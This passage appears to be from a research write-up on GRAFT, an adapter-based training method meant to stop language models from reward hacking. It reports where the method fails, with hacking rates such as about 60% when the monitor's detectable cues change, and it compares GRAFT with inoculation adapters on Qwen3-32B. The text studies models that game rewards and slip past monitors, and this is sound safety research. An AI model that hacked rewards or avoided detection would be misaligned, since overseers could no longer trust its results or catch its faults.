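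The researchers chose tasks on which penalties fail, so we can't infer from the results how often penalties fail in practice. GRAFT also often did worse than a penalty on the intended task. It depends on the forget adapter learning something from detected hacks that also applies to undetected ones. On an addition task, when the researchers swapped which words the monitor could detect, the model trained with GRAFT hacked about 60% of the time. In a harder version of a sorting task, the model hacked on every kind of prompt, and GRAFT had no honest answers to reinforce. A penalty did slightly better there because it pushed the model to try something else.

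GRAFT resembles an inoculation adapter that the model learns during the run. Once the forget adapter makes hacks likely, an undetected hack is less surprising and changes the retain adapter less. Absorption may explain why unlabeled text mostly trains the forget weights in pretraining. It could also contribute here, but the evidence for that is weak.

The same paper compares the two kinds of adapter by fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on recorded attempts at programming tasks. Half the attempts contained hacks, and the training program had labels for only a fifth of those. When prompted to hack, the model trained with GRAFT never did. It also did better than a model trained with an inoculation adapter. A model trained on perfectly filtered data hacked on about 30% of tasks under the same prompt, as did Qwen3-32B before fine-tuning. The test had 99 tasks and one training run per method. Without the instruction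 to hack, most of the trained models hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks. These included the model trained with GRAFT without routing, which also solved more tasks honestly than the one trained with full GRAFT.
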